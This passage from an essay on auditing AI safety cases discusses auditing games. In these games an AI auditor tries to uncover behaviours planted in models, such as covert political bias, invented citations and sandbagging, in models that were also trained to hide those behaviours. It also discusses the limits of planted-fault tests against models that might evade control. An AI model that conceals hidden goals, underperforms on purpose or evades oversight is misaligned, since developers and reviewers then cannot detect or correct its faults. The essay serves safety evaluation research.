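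Other games have been harder or have given the auditors more help. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 game about sandbagging, auditors limited to questioning the models could not tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to work out which of two models was the harmful one, and received hints about what it did wrong.

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

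With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied opening passages for the model under investigation to continue. But the results depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded with 51% of the easiest group of models and 22% of the hardest, and tools that helped with the easy models often made no difference or lowered the success rate with the hard ones. A single score for a safety case reviewer could also mislead, because it would depend on who planted the faults and how.

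More evidence did not always help. When the auditor could read summaries of conversations that another AI tool had judged suspicious, its success rate fell to 31%. It questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. In another case, the summaries described a model's habit of becoming ever more enthusiastic, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. So a commissioner who gives a reviewer better access should still test whether the reviewer finds more faults.

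These success rates probably overstate the auditor's ability, for two reasons. It started with the information that every model had something to find, whereas most real reviewers don't know whether there is a serious fault at all. And one correct guess out of ten counted as a success, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. A safety reviewer who raised nine false alarms for every real fault would soon lose the developer's attention. On the other hand, newer models would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

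Auditing games also test only part of a reviewer's job. An auditor who can find a model's hidden behavior may still fail to notice that the test results in a safety case don't fully support its conclusion.

### Are planted faults too easy?

Anthropic had cited auditing games as evidence that its auditors could detect bad behaviour. In its pilot review, METR objected that it was unsurprising that people and AI systems could find behaviours so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially if they could see the training data. METR thought this was little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch much subtler or rarer problems.

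Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than real ones. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* points out that researchers build test models because they can't find real examples of the behaviour they worry about. The researchers have to be able to catch the test models, so these are by design easier to detect than the models that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a narrow habit trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually.

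But planted behaviour can also be too hard to find. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* notes that researchers can directly train a model to underperform, so it never has to reason its way to underperforming. A model that decided to underperform might leave traces of its reasoning that an auditor could find.

Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a reviewer who finds 60% of planted faults might find a much higher or lower share of the real ones. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a reviewer who misses a summary figure that contradicts the raw results is unlikely to spot a subtle flaw in the argument. Catching the contradiction doesn't show that they would spot the flaw.

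Comparing review methods is also more reliable than scoring one method alone. If reviewers who see the evidence first find 14 of 20 planted faults on average, and reviewers who see everything at once find 10, the difference suggests that staged release helps with faults of that kind, even if real faults are harder to find. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring in a similar way, on models with known bad behaviour or on incidents that people had already identified.

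### Is it too early to audit?

Cotra has a more basic objection, which is that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because the science of how people might lose control of AI is still so new. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on tests of a model's behaviour, it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also points out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants researchers to establish what the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works before anyone writes the standards that auditors would enforce.

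Planted faults have a serious limitation as a test, because an expert can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. If nobody yet understands how a model might evade its developer's control, no test set will contain the most important mistake. A reviewer could find 19 of 20 planted faults and still be unable to recognise that one. A company could then use the high score to make a review look more scientific than it was.

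However, measuring reviewers' performance is part of building the science. Researchers could run the reading-order trial without a complete theory of attention. The trial tested a popular belief, and the results led researchers to doubt that it applied to screening at all. AuditBench likewise showed that tools could reveal useful evidence and still fail to help an auditor, which would have been hard to learn by arguing about the tools in principle.

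Many of the faults found in real safety cases were also ordinary. Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about training, and its staff overlooked a set of transcripts. Testing whether a reviewer would catch such mistakes doesn't require a mature science of AI risk.

Cotra would check the evaluators mainly by having them publish their evidence and methods. Publication would not help much with evidence a reviewer never looked for, since readers may not know it exists. Planted faults can reveal some of those omissions, because whoever planted them knows what the reviewer should have found.

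The two approaches therefore work best together. Evaluators could publish their scores for each kind of fault, along with the planted faults. The test set couldn't be reused, because future reviewers could read the answers, but other scientists could see which dangers the test had left out and suggest harder faults for the next test.
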